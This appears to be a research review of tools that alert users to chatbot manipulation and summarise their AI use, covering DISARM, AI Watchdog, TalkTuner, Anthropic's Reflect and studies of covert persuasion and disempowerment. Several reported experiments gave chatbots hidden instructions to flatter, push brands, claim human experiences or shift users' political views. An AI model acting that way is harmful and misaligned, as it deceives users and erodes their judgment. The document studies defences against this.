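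2. A small tag appears under every reply that uses a manipulative tactic, including the earlier ones. It gives only the broad type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. Users who want more detail can open the reply. The interface then highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic (one of 17), and explains how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.
4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label gives the share of replies that used a tactic and lists the chatbot's hidden aims. It stays folded away in a corner until the user opens it or the conversation ends.

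This layout came out of the pilot with 12 people, who rarely used the panel beside the chat. The same people did read the tags under the replies, which took no effort, and they opened the explanations when they were curious. One participant had felt the chatbot pushing, "but I didn't know how" until the tag gave it a name. The panel covered the same tactics as the tags, so its position and length seem to have been the problem. The tags were short and sat where people were already looking, while the panel was long and competed with the conversation. (The 12 were volunteers from the researchers' own networks, all with a degree or studying for one, so less patient users might ignore the tags too.)

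Participants also lost interest in the disclosures when the manipulation was obvious. Smith and colleagues therefore made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

### The effect on beliefs and trust

In that experiment, 488 Americans rated how true eight statements were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic from the statements they believed least and asked the chatbot for advice about it. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for someone who asked about managing money. A randomly chosen 238 people used DISARM, and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window. Everyone sent seven to ten messages and rated the statement again straight afterwards.

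Belief in the statement the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% smaller increase. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), so DISARM could plausibly have prevented anywhere from about half of the shift to all of it.

People who used DISARM trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (*d* = −0.84) and considered it less ethical (−0.85) and less reliable (−0.78). On a seven-point scale, they rated its advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30). They also had less intention of following the advice, but this effect was smaller (−0.52). People's confidence in their own ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the alerts don't seem to have left them unsure of themselves.

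The experiment compared all of DISARM with nothing, so it is hard to tell which part produced the effect. The notice after the third reply may account for much of it, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card halved the shift in opinion without any alerts on individual replies. A third group that saw only the notice would have shown what the tags add.

The chatbot also had instructions to back off when the user resisted. If DISARM made people resist more, the chatbot probably also manipulated them less, and a more persistent one might have changed their minds more. As with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, people may have under-reported how much they had changed their minds.

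### Alerts drawn from the chatbot's own plan

The most serious limit is that the alerts depended on access to the chatbot's plans, which people running manipulative chatbots outside the laboratory are unlikely to give. Before writing each reply, the chatbot made a plan that chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and DISARM took its tags from this plan. That was a sensible way to test the display separately from the detector.

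Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same ones. They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. κ was only 0.352 to 0.486 between the two researchers, and 0.010 to 0.106 between the language model and the researchers. The team did not pursue the classifier further.

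The low agreement between the researchers is perhaps the bigger problem, because even a better model would have no clear standard of human judgement to match. The 78% figure is best read as what DISARM can do with almost perfect information about the chatbot's tactics.

### Alerts from a working classifier

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested alerts from a classifier whose only input was the conversation. An animated dog sits beside the chat and barks when the classifier detects one of five manipulative patterns. The alert shows the suspected pattern and a question that prompts the user to think again.

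The 150 American participants planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a work presentation about social media. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies by flattering them, favouring one brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics they hadn't asked about, or encouraging something harmful. After each of these replies, participants chose whether to go along with the chatbot. In one case, it promoted a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

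The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | *p*, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Alert that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.147 |

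Only the dismissable alert made a statistically significant difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 8 to 28 percentage points. Half the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the alert would work better if people had to write an answer. They found no sign of this, but the two types of alert did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.194), so it is too early to say that requiring an answer did harm.

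The briefings may well have worked. Compliance was about 12 points lower with them, two-thirds of the reduction seen with the dismissable alert, and an experiment with 30 people per group will often miss an effect of that size. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which a general warning before a political chat cut persuasion by about 46%. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that a warning has to reveal the direction of the influence.

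### Noticing and resisting are different things

Participants in the AI Watchdog study could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative reply, and the median person in every group flagged nothing. The dismissable alert changed people's choices but did not increase their flagging.

Flagging is a poor measure of noticing, though. It takes an extra click in the middle of another task, and people who have just seen an alert about a problem have little reason to report it again. A rating at the end of the study is more informative. Participants rated how present manipulative patterns had been, from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.12 with dismissable alerts and 3.51 without help. A rough confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points lower with alerts to 0.3 points higher, so the alerts probably increased awareness only slightly, if at all.

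Strangely, people who saw about a dozen alerts did not report more manipulation. Perhaps the alerts made them stop and compare the options without convincing them that the chatbot was manipulating them.

People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Participants flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, a higher share than for any other pattern, but still went along with 73.3% of them. They flagged 4% of the flattering replies and went along with 77%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

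DISARM's users noticed the manipulation but often didn't visibly resist it. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages these users sent and found no resistance in 40.5%. Users disputed the advice itself in 28.4% of messages, for example by pointing out that it didn't fit their circumstances. They tried to redirect the chatbot in 24%, such as by asking for other options, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%.

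The more often people went along with the chatbot, the further they tended to shift towards its position (*r* = 0.28). This doesn't show that arguing back protects them, because people who are hard to persuade would argue more anyway.

### How often would the alerts be wrong?

AI Watchdog's classifier was the best of nine that the researchers tried. It agreed with the script on 92% of replies when they selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable alerts, it missed an average of 1.27 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised 4.07 alerts on the 18 neutral replies. About a third of the alerts were therefore false:

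4.07 ÷ (8.73 + 4.07) ≈ 0.32

A few of these false alarms may have been correct, since the chatbot sometimes used manipulation without being instructed to. But when two of the researchers checked a sample, each found manipulation in only 2% of the neutral replies, so most were probably mistakes.

A much larger share of alerts would be false in ordinary use, because manipulation is presumably rarer there than in an experiment where more than a third of replies are manipulative. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 replies are manipulative. A classifier with the same error rates would correctly flag about 44 of them. It would also wrongly flag 22.6% of the other 950, or about 215 replies, so about five out of six alerts would be false.

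This classifier's task was also fairly easy. The chatbot had instructions to give blatant examples, such as claiming to remember the smell of bread, and human raters agreed well on which replies were manipulative (κ = 0.78). Smith and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made their chatbot subtle and divided its behaviour into 17 tactics. Detection may therefore work best on blatant manipulation, which people need the least help spotting.

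Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a test of wearable fact-checkers in which false alarms steered people away from accurate information. Their own study can't show whether the barking dog had a similar effect, because the paper reports compliance only after manipulative replies, even though participants also made choices after neutral ones. The alerts may have made people better at rejecting bad suggestions, or just more likely to reject any suggestion.

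There is some evidence on whether warnings make people distrust AI in general. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warnings lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, and the confidence interval (−2.35 to 0.69) rules out a large fall. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, and the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the alerts (*d* = −0.32). But Smith and colleagues measured these attitudes the second time after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the results don't isolate the effect of the alerts.

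A stable trust rating is only partly reassuring, because people can keep trusting AI in general while rejecting good advice from the chatbot they are using. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings helped people hold on to economic misconceptions. Neither alert study included a group with an honest chatbot, so neither could test whether alerts make people reject good advice.

### Would people stop noticing the alerts?

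Both studies measured a single session of about half an hour, so neither shows whether any effect would last once people got used to the alerts and panels. Smith and colleagues list habituation among the questions they left open.

The closest evidence comes from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In another study they cite, people often disregarded messages that interrupted them during a task, but did so much less when the same messages arrived at a quieter moment. DISARM's design partly addresses these problems by interrupting people only once and then relying on unobtrusive tags.

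False alarms would probably speed up habituation, because users who learn that most alerts are wrong have good reason to ignore the next one. With the invented error rates above, someone who reads 28 chatbot replies a day would see about 50 alerts a week, more than 40 of them wrong. Wellspent's frequent reminders still worked in their second week, but users had chosen the apps and time limits themselves.

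### Reading what the chatbot has inferred about its user

Someone with access to the model itself does not have to guess from the text. TalkTuner, the panel that shows a chatbot's user model, reads its information from the model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a known age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.
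2. They fed these to the chatbot and added an unfinished sentence at the end, such as "I think the gender of this user is".
3. At the last word, they recorded the chatbot's internal activity, which at each layer of the network is a list of 5,120 numbers.
4. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the user's characteristic from those numbers.

Each probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

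*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers, *θ* is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Each category, such as "older adult", has its own probe.

To change the user model, TalkTuner adds a fixed pattern to the activity while the chatbot writes its answer:

new *x* = *x* + *N* × *v*

The pattern *v* comes from a second set of probes, trained on the activity at the end of the user's own message, and *N* sets how strongly it is applied. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions for each characteristic. In 93–100% of cases, another language model could tell which of two answers the chatbot had written for which kind of user. This is good evidence that the chatbot uses the patterns the probes found, rather than the patterns merely accompanying its answers.

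The probes were 94–98% accurate on artificial conversations that were not used to train them. With the 19 real participants, accuracy across age, gender and education reached 78% after six messages. Accuracy over the whole conversation was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but the sample is too small to say much about that gap.

The panel could accurately show what the chatbot had assumed about a user even when the assumption was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. For someone trying to understand a strange answer, seeing this mistake is more useful than seeing a correct guess about themselves.

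Participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, first in a normal chat, then with the panel, and finally with controls for changing the profile. Many used the controls to see what the chatbot would tell somebody else. One asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, switched the profile to low socioeconomic status, and got an 8-day trip. Some women received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Nearly half the participants found some biased behaviour.

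Participants wanted to keep seeing the user model (6.11 on a seven-point scale), although five described it as uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of this model. That could mislead them, because an accurate model also makes it easier for the chatbot to manipulate them.

TalkTuner's panel was in the same place on the screen as the one Smith and colleagues abandoned, but it showed only four short lines, which users could change to see how the answer changed. Its participants were also thinking aloud for a researcher, which gave them more reason to look at the panel than they would have at home.

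### Displays since TalkTuner

Later displays have also shown users the chatbot's own character. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half saw a chart of the traits their instructions would produce, such as empathy or a tendency to flatter, calculated from the model's internal activity.

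People rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it didn't change what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 in the group without the chart, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13), but their trust had not risen significantly more, so part of the gap may have been there from the start. If the chart did raise trust, that would be worrying, because it left people no more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

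In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the same team tested a chart that updates after every message (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). They had 246 people chat with a chatbot for 10 minutes and then rate it on six traits. People with a chart gave ratings closer to the readings from the model's internal activity than people without one (*d* = 0.36), and ratings were closer with the live chart than with a fixed one (*d* = 0.32).

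This shows that people read and absorbed the live chart, but not that they judged the chatbot's behaviour any better, because the correct answers were averages of the readings the chart displayed. One participant ignored the chart, saying they could judge the replies for themselves, and gave the chatbot the highest possible score for empathy. This counted as a large error in the study because the readings had been on the unempathetic side throughout. But the replies did read as supportive, and the participant may have described them accurately.

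Readings like these could eventually replace the text classifier behind an alert. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, suggests that a dashboard could display a warning when safety-relevant features become active. This would require either the chatbot company's cooperation or a model that anyone can inspect. A cooperative company could go further and block the manipulative reply before anyone sees it, as Smith and colleagues propose. Users most need alerts when the company can't be relied on to do this, but that is also when access to the model's internal activity is least likely.

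Other researchers have studied what chatbots infer about people. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), users wanted to see how a chatbot's memory of them influenced its replies, and they struggled to manage information it had inferred without their providing it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda* (2026), people chatted with a bot for a month and then, in interviews, saw the psychological profile it had been using.

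Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chat histories. Each inference linked to the messages behind it. A request for help with a sick-leave email might lead to a guess about pressure at work. Participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to have that information. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers doing so. The display showed what a model could infer from someone's chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT has inferred or uses in its replies.

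## What can a dashboard show about months of AI use?

Alerts concern single replies, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year may also want to know what those conversations add up to. In July 2026 Anthropic released Reflect, a dashboard for users of its chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it should help people decide whether the way they use Claude fits their goals.

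The user opens Reflect in the settings and chooses a period of up to a year. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* lists what the page then shows:

- a short written summary of the period
- the user's most active day, peak hour and total number of conversations, with a chart of daily activity
- the topics the user brought to Claude, each with a percentage
- observations about how the user works with Claude, each with a suggested next step

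Reflect also occasionally shows users a question, such as what they would like to keep doing without help even if Claude could do it faster, and then offers to discuss the answer.

Claude writes the recap only when the user opens the page, so someone who never looks in the settings never gets one. Apple's weekly report, by contrast, comes with a notification.

Users can also set two kinds of reminder, described in Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. A break reminder appears after an amount of time with Claude in a day that the user chooses, and the user can stop, snooze it or dismiss it. Quiet hours are times the user sets aside for something else, and opening Claude during them brings up a reminder with a "Continue" button. Neither control locks the user out, so they resemble the phone limits that people can lift instantly.

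The recap leaves out incognito chats, conversations that use a connected health service, and work done in Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and longer tasks, so it may miss most of a programmer's use of Claude. The summary never leads with sensitive topics or gives a count or percentage for them. This is considerate, since Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* points out that even a high-level summary can reveal personal patterns, but some sensitive topics are among those where a chatbot's influence matters most.

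At launch, Reflect did not show total time spent, although Anthropic plans to add it. Ryn Linthicum, the company's head of wellbeing policy, said the product team "didn't want to maximise" that number, according to The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*. The break reminders already depend on counting minutes, so the reason for leaving it out was presumably not technical.

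### A dashboard that also promotes the product

According to The Next Web, TechCrunch argued that Reflect was "quietly selling you on AI". A list of everything Claude has done for someone can make Claude seem indispensable. Reflect may also advise people to start a Project, which saves them repeating background in every chat but makes it harder to switch to a rival. TechCrunch compared Reflect to Gmail Meter, a 2012 tool whose email statistics reminded people how much they relied on Gmail. The Verge noted that Reflect is meant to help people use Claude less, but prompts them to talk to Claude about it.

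Linthicum answered that Anthropic wanted to make people better at using Claude without encouraging them to spend more time on it. If TechCrunch is right instead, people who see the suggestions should later use Claude more than people who see the same recap without them. Anthropic could test this by removing the suggestions for a random half of users. Its announcement and help pages do not report any effects on behaviour, and there seems to be no published study of whether Reflect changes how people use Claude.

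Other companies offer some of the same features. OpenAI has shown break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions since August 2025, and its parental controls let parents set quiet hours. It released a yearly recap in December 2025. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, notifies people after an hour.

California and New York now require some reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, but not a suggestion to take a break.

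The results for TikTok's prompt and for AI labels give little reason to expect either law to have much effect. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening might never see California's reminder.

### Energy use in a chatbot

The closest thing to a field test of a chatbot usage dashboard is a study of electricity use. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) gave 11 regular chatbot users a prototype for five days. It estimated the energy each prompt would use before the user sent it, gave another estimate with the reply, and added up recent use on a dashboard. Users could switch between energy-efficient, balanced and high-performance modes.

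Participants opened the dashboard 41 times, an average of 3.7 times each. That is a lot compared with most displays, but the researchers had recruited people from their own networks and sent them two reminders a day to use the prototype and fill in a survey. The paper is inconsistent about whether visits peaked on the first day or the last, so it is unclear whether interest was fading.

Ten of the 11 participants said they regularly chose the efficient mode when accuracy wasn't critical, and 56% of logged prompts used it. Most also said that knowing how much energy their prompts used had influenced how they wrote them, but the logged prompts did not get shorter.

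Leaving prompts alone may have been sensible. The prototype estimated energy in watt-hours (Wh) from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. For the high-performance mode, the formula was:

energy = 0.00021 × prompt tokens + 0.00083 × reply tokens + 0.02

A 200-token prompt with a 500-token reply uses about 0.48 Wh. Halving the prompt saves 0.02 Wh, or 4%, if the reply stays the same length. Switching to the efficient mode saves 94%. These figures are estimates, not measurements, but if they are right, users would have saved more energy by switching modes than by writing shorter prompts.

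Patkar and colleagues calculate that participants' choices cut energy use by 47% compared with a hypothetical week in which every prompt went to the high-performance mode. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how often these people would have picked the efficient mode if they had had the switch but no energy figures. The switch alone may have caused most of the reduction, much as the menu of news pages caused most of the effect on Facebook.

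### Minutes or intentions

Energy use has an obvious unit, but it is less clear what a dashboard should count to show whether AI is good for its user.

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users, and in September it followed up with 624 of them. The survey measured life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt, as four aspects of wellbeing. It also measured how deliberately people used AI and whether they felt in control of their use. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

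Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the full report, says that people who used AI more deliberately scored better on all four measures. The strongest correlation, with self-knowledge, was 0.36, so deliberate use statistically accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge between people. Active minutes, active days and the number of chats showed no clear link.

Wellbeing's correlations with deliberateness and with amount of use are not quite comparable, which weakens the apparent case for leaving minutes off the dashboard. People rated both their wellbeing and their deliberateness in a survey, and someone in a good mood may give higher answers to both. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the figures for amount of use came from usage data, so mood could not inflate that correlation in the same way. The data also cover only Claude,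 and some of these people presumably use other chatbots.

The survey is observational, so it can't show that using AI more deliberately would make anyone better off. People who know themselves well may do most things deliberately, including using AI. Harvard Kennedy School describes a less reassuring survey of over 20,000 American adults, in which those who used AI more had more symptoms of depression. The same caution applies, since depression may lead people to chatbots rather than the other way round.

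Feeling capable was the only aspect of wellbeing that fell significantly among people who answered twice, from 4.21 to 4.12. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. Only 28% of the original sample answered again, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so the drop could be due to Claude or to something else, such as a bad job market. The result still suggests that a dashboard could usefully track what people can still do without help. That would require an occasional test, because a chat log records only what they did with Claude.

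More than a third of respondents said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. A dashboard could measure this if users reported, after a few randomly chosen chats, whether they had really needed help. Since being asked might itself make people more deliberate about using AI, researchers running a trial would have to ask the comparison group too.

### Signs of undermined judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious harm, disempowerment. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

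Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of someone who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If the chatbot agrees without question, the person's beliefs may become less accurate. If it says that protecting oneself matters more than communicating, it may replace the person's own priorities. If it drafts an angry message and the person sends it unchanged, they may later regret it.

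The researchers used Claude to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *potential* harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

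At these rates, a personal tally of severe cases would be nearly useless to most people. Someone who has 100 conversations a month would have one with severe potential for distorted beliefs about every 13 months. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless conversations, the dashboard would show about 13 false alarms in that time.

But Anthropic writes that the cases most often involve people who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions. For them, a monthly record could reveal a pattern that no single reply shows, such as asking Claude to write every difficult message to a partner. Anthropic's own safeguards mostly analyze individual exchanges, and the company says they may miss patterns that build up over time.

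Reflect would probably not show such a pattern clearly. The potential for harm was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, some of which presumably involve sensitive topics that the recap mentions only in general terms. A recap that counted these conversations would tell users more, but it would also upset them more and do more damage if someone else saw it.

Asking people whether they liked a conversation would not help much either. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, but stayed high when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A dashboard could instead prompt users a few weeks after a decision to say whether they still agree with it. This might identify messages people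 regret, but would miss false beliefs they still hold.

This study is observational too. People in a crisis may ask a chatbot to make their decisions because they are already struggling, and some might have made worse decisions alone.

### No record of what the person would have believed

A dashboard can't add up influence the way a phone adds up screen time. Influence is the difference between what someone believes now and what they would have believed without the AI, and only their current beliefs leave a record.

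Suppose a dashboard asks someone in January how strongly they support a rent freeze, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they answer 40. In July, after many conversations about housing, they answer 55. Then:

change of 15 points = effect of the chatbot + effect of everything else

In those six months the person's rent may have gone up, a friend may have lost a flat, and an election campaign may have started. The chatbot could have caused all of the 15-point shift or none of it, or it could have reduced a shift that would otherwise have reached 20 points.

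The problem is much smaller in a ten-minute experiment, because little else can influence people in that time. Over months, researchers need a comparison group, and even then they learn only the average effect, so they can't tell any individual how much the AI has influenced them.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version.

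After eight weeks, covert persuasion had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Some users of the ordinary chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted the same answer by 21 percentage points.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% of people with the persuasive version still never encountered the subject. Even among people who heard the chatbot's argument because of the experiment, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, so low exposure doesn't fully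 explain the small effect.

The result is reassuring, but it covers only one quiet instruction on one topic. It doesn't rule out larger effects from a chatbot whose training, not just its instructions, pushes people in one direction. Velez and colleagues also note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

A personal dashboard could not have revealed the shift, because an average change of 0.05 points on a five-point scale is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in one person's answers. A count of the chatbot's arguments would have been a poor substitute. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any more.

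A baseline for what the chatbot says is easier to find. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to see how often basic income would come up. They suggest that independent auditors could look for chatbots that start giving more political answers to the same prompts. A dashboard could similarly replay some of a user's questions through an older version of the chatbot or a competitor's and show where the answers differ. This would reveal a new slant but not one that all the chatbots compared share. It also wouldn't show whether the user had been persuaded.

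### How many people it takes to see one point

Researchers can estimate slow influence if they have enough people. Suppose they measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where answers have a standard deviation of 22 points, and want an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two groups with the usual 5% two-sided test. They need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² ÷ 1² ≈ 7,600

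The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A yes-or-no question needs more people, because the standard deviation of its answers can be as high as 50 percentage points. At that standard deviation, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point would take about 39,000 people per group.

Recording people's opinions beforehand makes the results much more precise. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, comparing only the groups' final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.040 standard deviations. The actual figure was 0.018, presumably because the analysis took people's earlier answers into account. Getting that precision from final answers alone would have required almost five times as many participants. The same gain would cut the 7,600 participants to about 1,600.

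A dashboard's effect is harder to detect than the influence itself, because the dashboard can remove only part of that influence. If a fifth of people look at the dashboard, and it halves a 1-point shift among them, the average difference is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points. Detecting this would take 100 times as many people as detecting the full shift, or about 760,000 per group (about 160,000 with the more precise method). A trial should therefore use a main outcome that a dashboard could plausibly change by more.

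### A trial of a dashboard for AI use

A study could build on Reflect's own question. At the start, every participant would name a task they want to keep doing themselves, such as writing personal messages or working out the first version of an argument. The main outcome would be how often the logs show them handing that task to the chatbot. This would measure behaviour against a goal the person chose, and researchers wouldn't need to know what the person would otherwise have believed.

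After a month of logging without any display, the researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. No recap.
2. A monthly recap like Reflect's, which appears in the chat window so that people don't have to look for it.
3. The same recap without the suggestions for further use.
4. A recap that also lists how often the person handed over their chosen task, and asks whether they still agree with a few of the decisions the chatbot helped them make.

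Comparing the second and third groups would test TechCrunch's criticism. Comparing the second and fourth would show whether a record tied to a personal goal works better than a list of topics and peak hours. All four groups would have the same break reminders and quiet hours, so these wouldn't affect the comparisons.

The displays would run for six months. The researchers would then withdraw the display from a random half of each group that had one, as Allcott and Rogers did with the electricity letters, and keep logging for three more months. The analysis would count everyone in the group they started in, including people who closed every recap unread. To detect an effect of *d* = 0.1 between any two groups, the trial would need about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 6,300 in total, before allowing for drop-out.

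The researchers would also need other measures. People could do the chosen task without AI at the start and the end, to see whether they had kept the skill. Logs from phones and browsers would show whether people had moved the task to another chatbot.

Influence on beliefs could be a secondary outcome. With participants' advance consent, the researchers could end the trial with one openly persuasive conversation, using sound arguments for some people and misleading ones for others. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, such a conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If a recap halved that effect, about 480 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. This would measure how well people resist arguments in a single chat, which may not predict how their beliefs drift slowly over months.

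A trial like this would be large, but it has precedents. MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and Velez and colleagues had over 3,000 people use the researchers' own chatbot for three months. Outside researchers would learn more from people's normal use of a commercial chatbot, but they need the company's help to study it. Anthropic has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data. Those studies used existing records, whereas a trial would also need the company to let outside researchers randomly assign users to dashboards.

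## If people look and do not change, has the dashboard failed?

Zimmermann's students looked at their screen-time reports, became better at estimating their use, and went on using their phones as much as before. The reports failed if their purpose was to reduce phone use, but people disagree about what such reports are for.

On the informed-choice view, a dashboard's purpose is to help people decide for themselves. Someone who learns that they watch four hours of YouTube a day and keeps watching that much has made a better-informed decision than before, and may be content with the amount.

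Critics object that dashboards shift responsibility from companies to users. Users have to find the dashboard, interpret it and resist a product that hasn't changed, while the company can point to the dashboard as its response to the problem.

Some researchers go further and argue that disclosure can leave people worse off than if they had learned nothing.

### What people would pay to know, or not to know

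Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, estimated what Opower's home energy reports are worth to the people who receive them. A utility in New York State sent up to four reports on natural gas use to about 10,000 households in the winter of 2014–15. The last one came with a survey that offered choices such as:

- four more reports next winter and a $9 cheque
- a $10 cheque and no reports

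Anyone who preferred the first option valued the reports at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to avoid the reports. Households then received cheques, reports or both depending on their answers, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

The average household would pay about $2.80 for a second winter of reports, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% would have refused free reports or even paid to avoid them. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average amount they would pay by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

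Evaluations of such programmes usually compare the cost of sending the reports with the value of the energy saved. Allcott and Kessler also counted what it costs a household to save energy, such as money for insulation, time spent adjusting the thermostat, a colder living room and guilt. These costs came to about $2.10 per household, which implies:

value to the household = money saved on gas − cost of saving it

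$2.80 ≈ $4.90 − $2.10

The second year of reports left society $0.77 better off per household, after accounting for the programme's cost and its effects on everyone else. Ignoring the $2.10 would have made the gain look almost four times as large. So a display can change behaviour and still leave many of the people who receive it worse off.

An earlier version of the paper, Allcott and Kessler (2016), estimated that too few people would sign up if reports went only to those who asked for them. The published version instead proposes sending reports to the households predicted to benefit most, which would double the gain.

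The same method could be applied to screen-time reports, but the dollar figures don't carry over because these reports don't lower anyone's gas bill. A chatbot company, for example, could ask subscribers to choose between keeping their monthly recap and getting a small credit on their bill.

### Are the people who carry on content?

Most of the New York households valued the reports, which supports the informed-choice view. But people can value a record of their behaviour and still be unhappy with what it shows.

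In surveys, about half of American adults say they use their smartphones too much, and most of those say they have tried to cut back in the past year. Participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment were willing to give up money to keep a feature that restricted them. This is probably stronger evidence that people are unhappy with their phone use, since answering a survey requires no sacrifice.

The experiment on Facebook news pages provides better evidence. Information alone didn't detectably change which pages people followed. In another randomly chosen group, most people changed their pages once a one-click menu made this easy, and their choices moved closer to what they had said they wanted. At least some people in the information group therefore probably kept their pages because changing them was inconvenient, rather than because they were happy with them.

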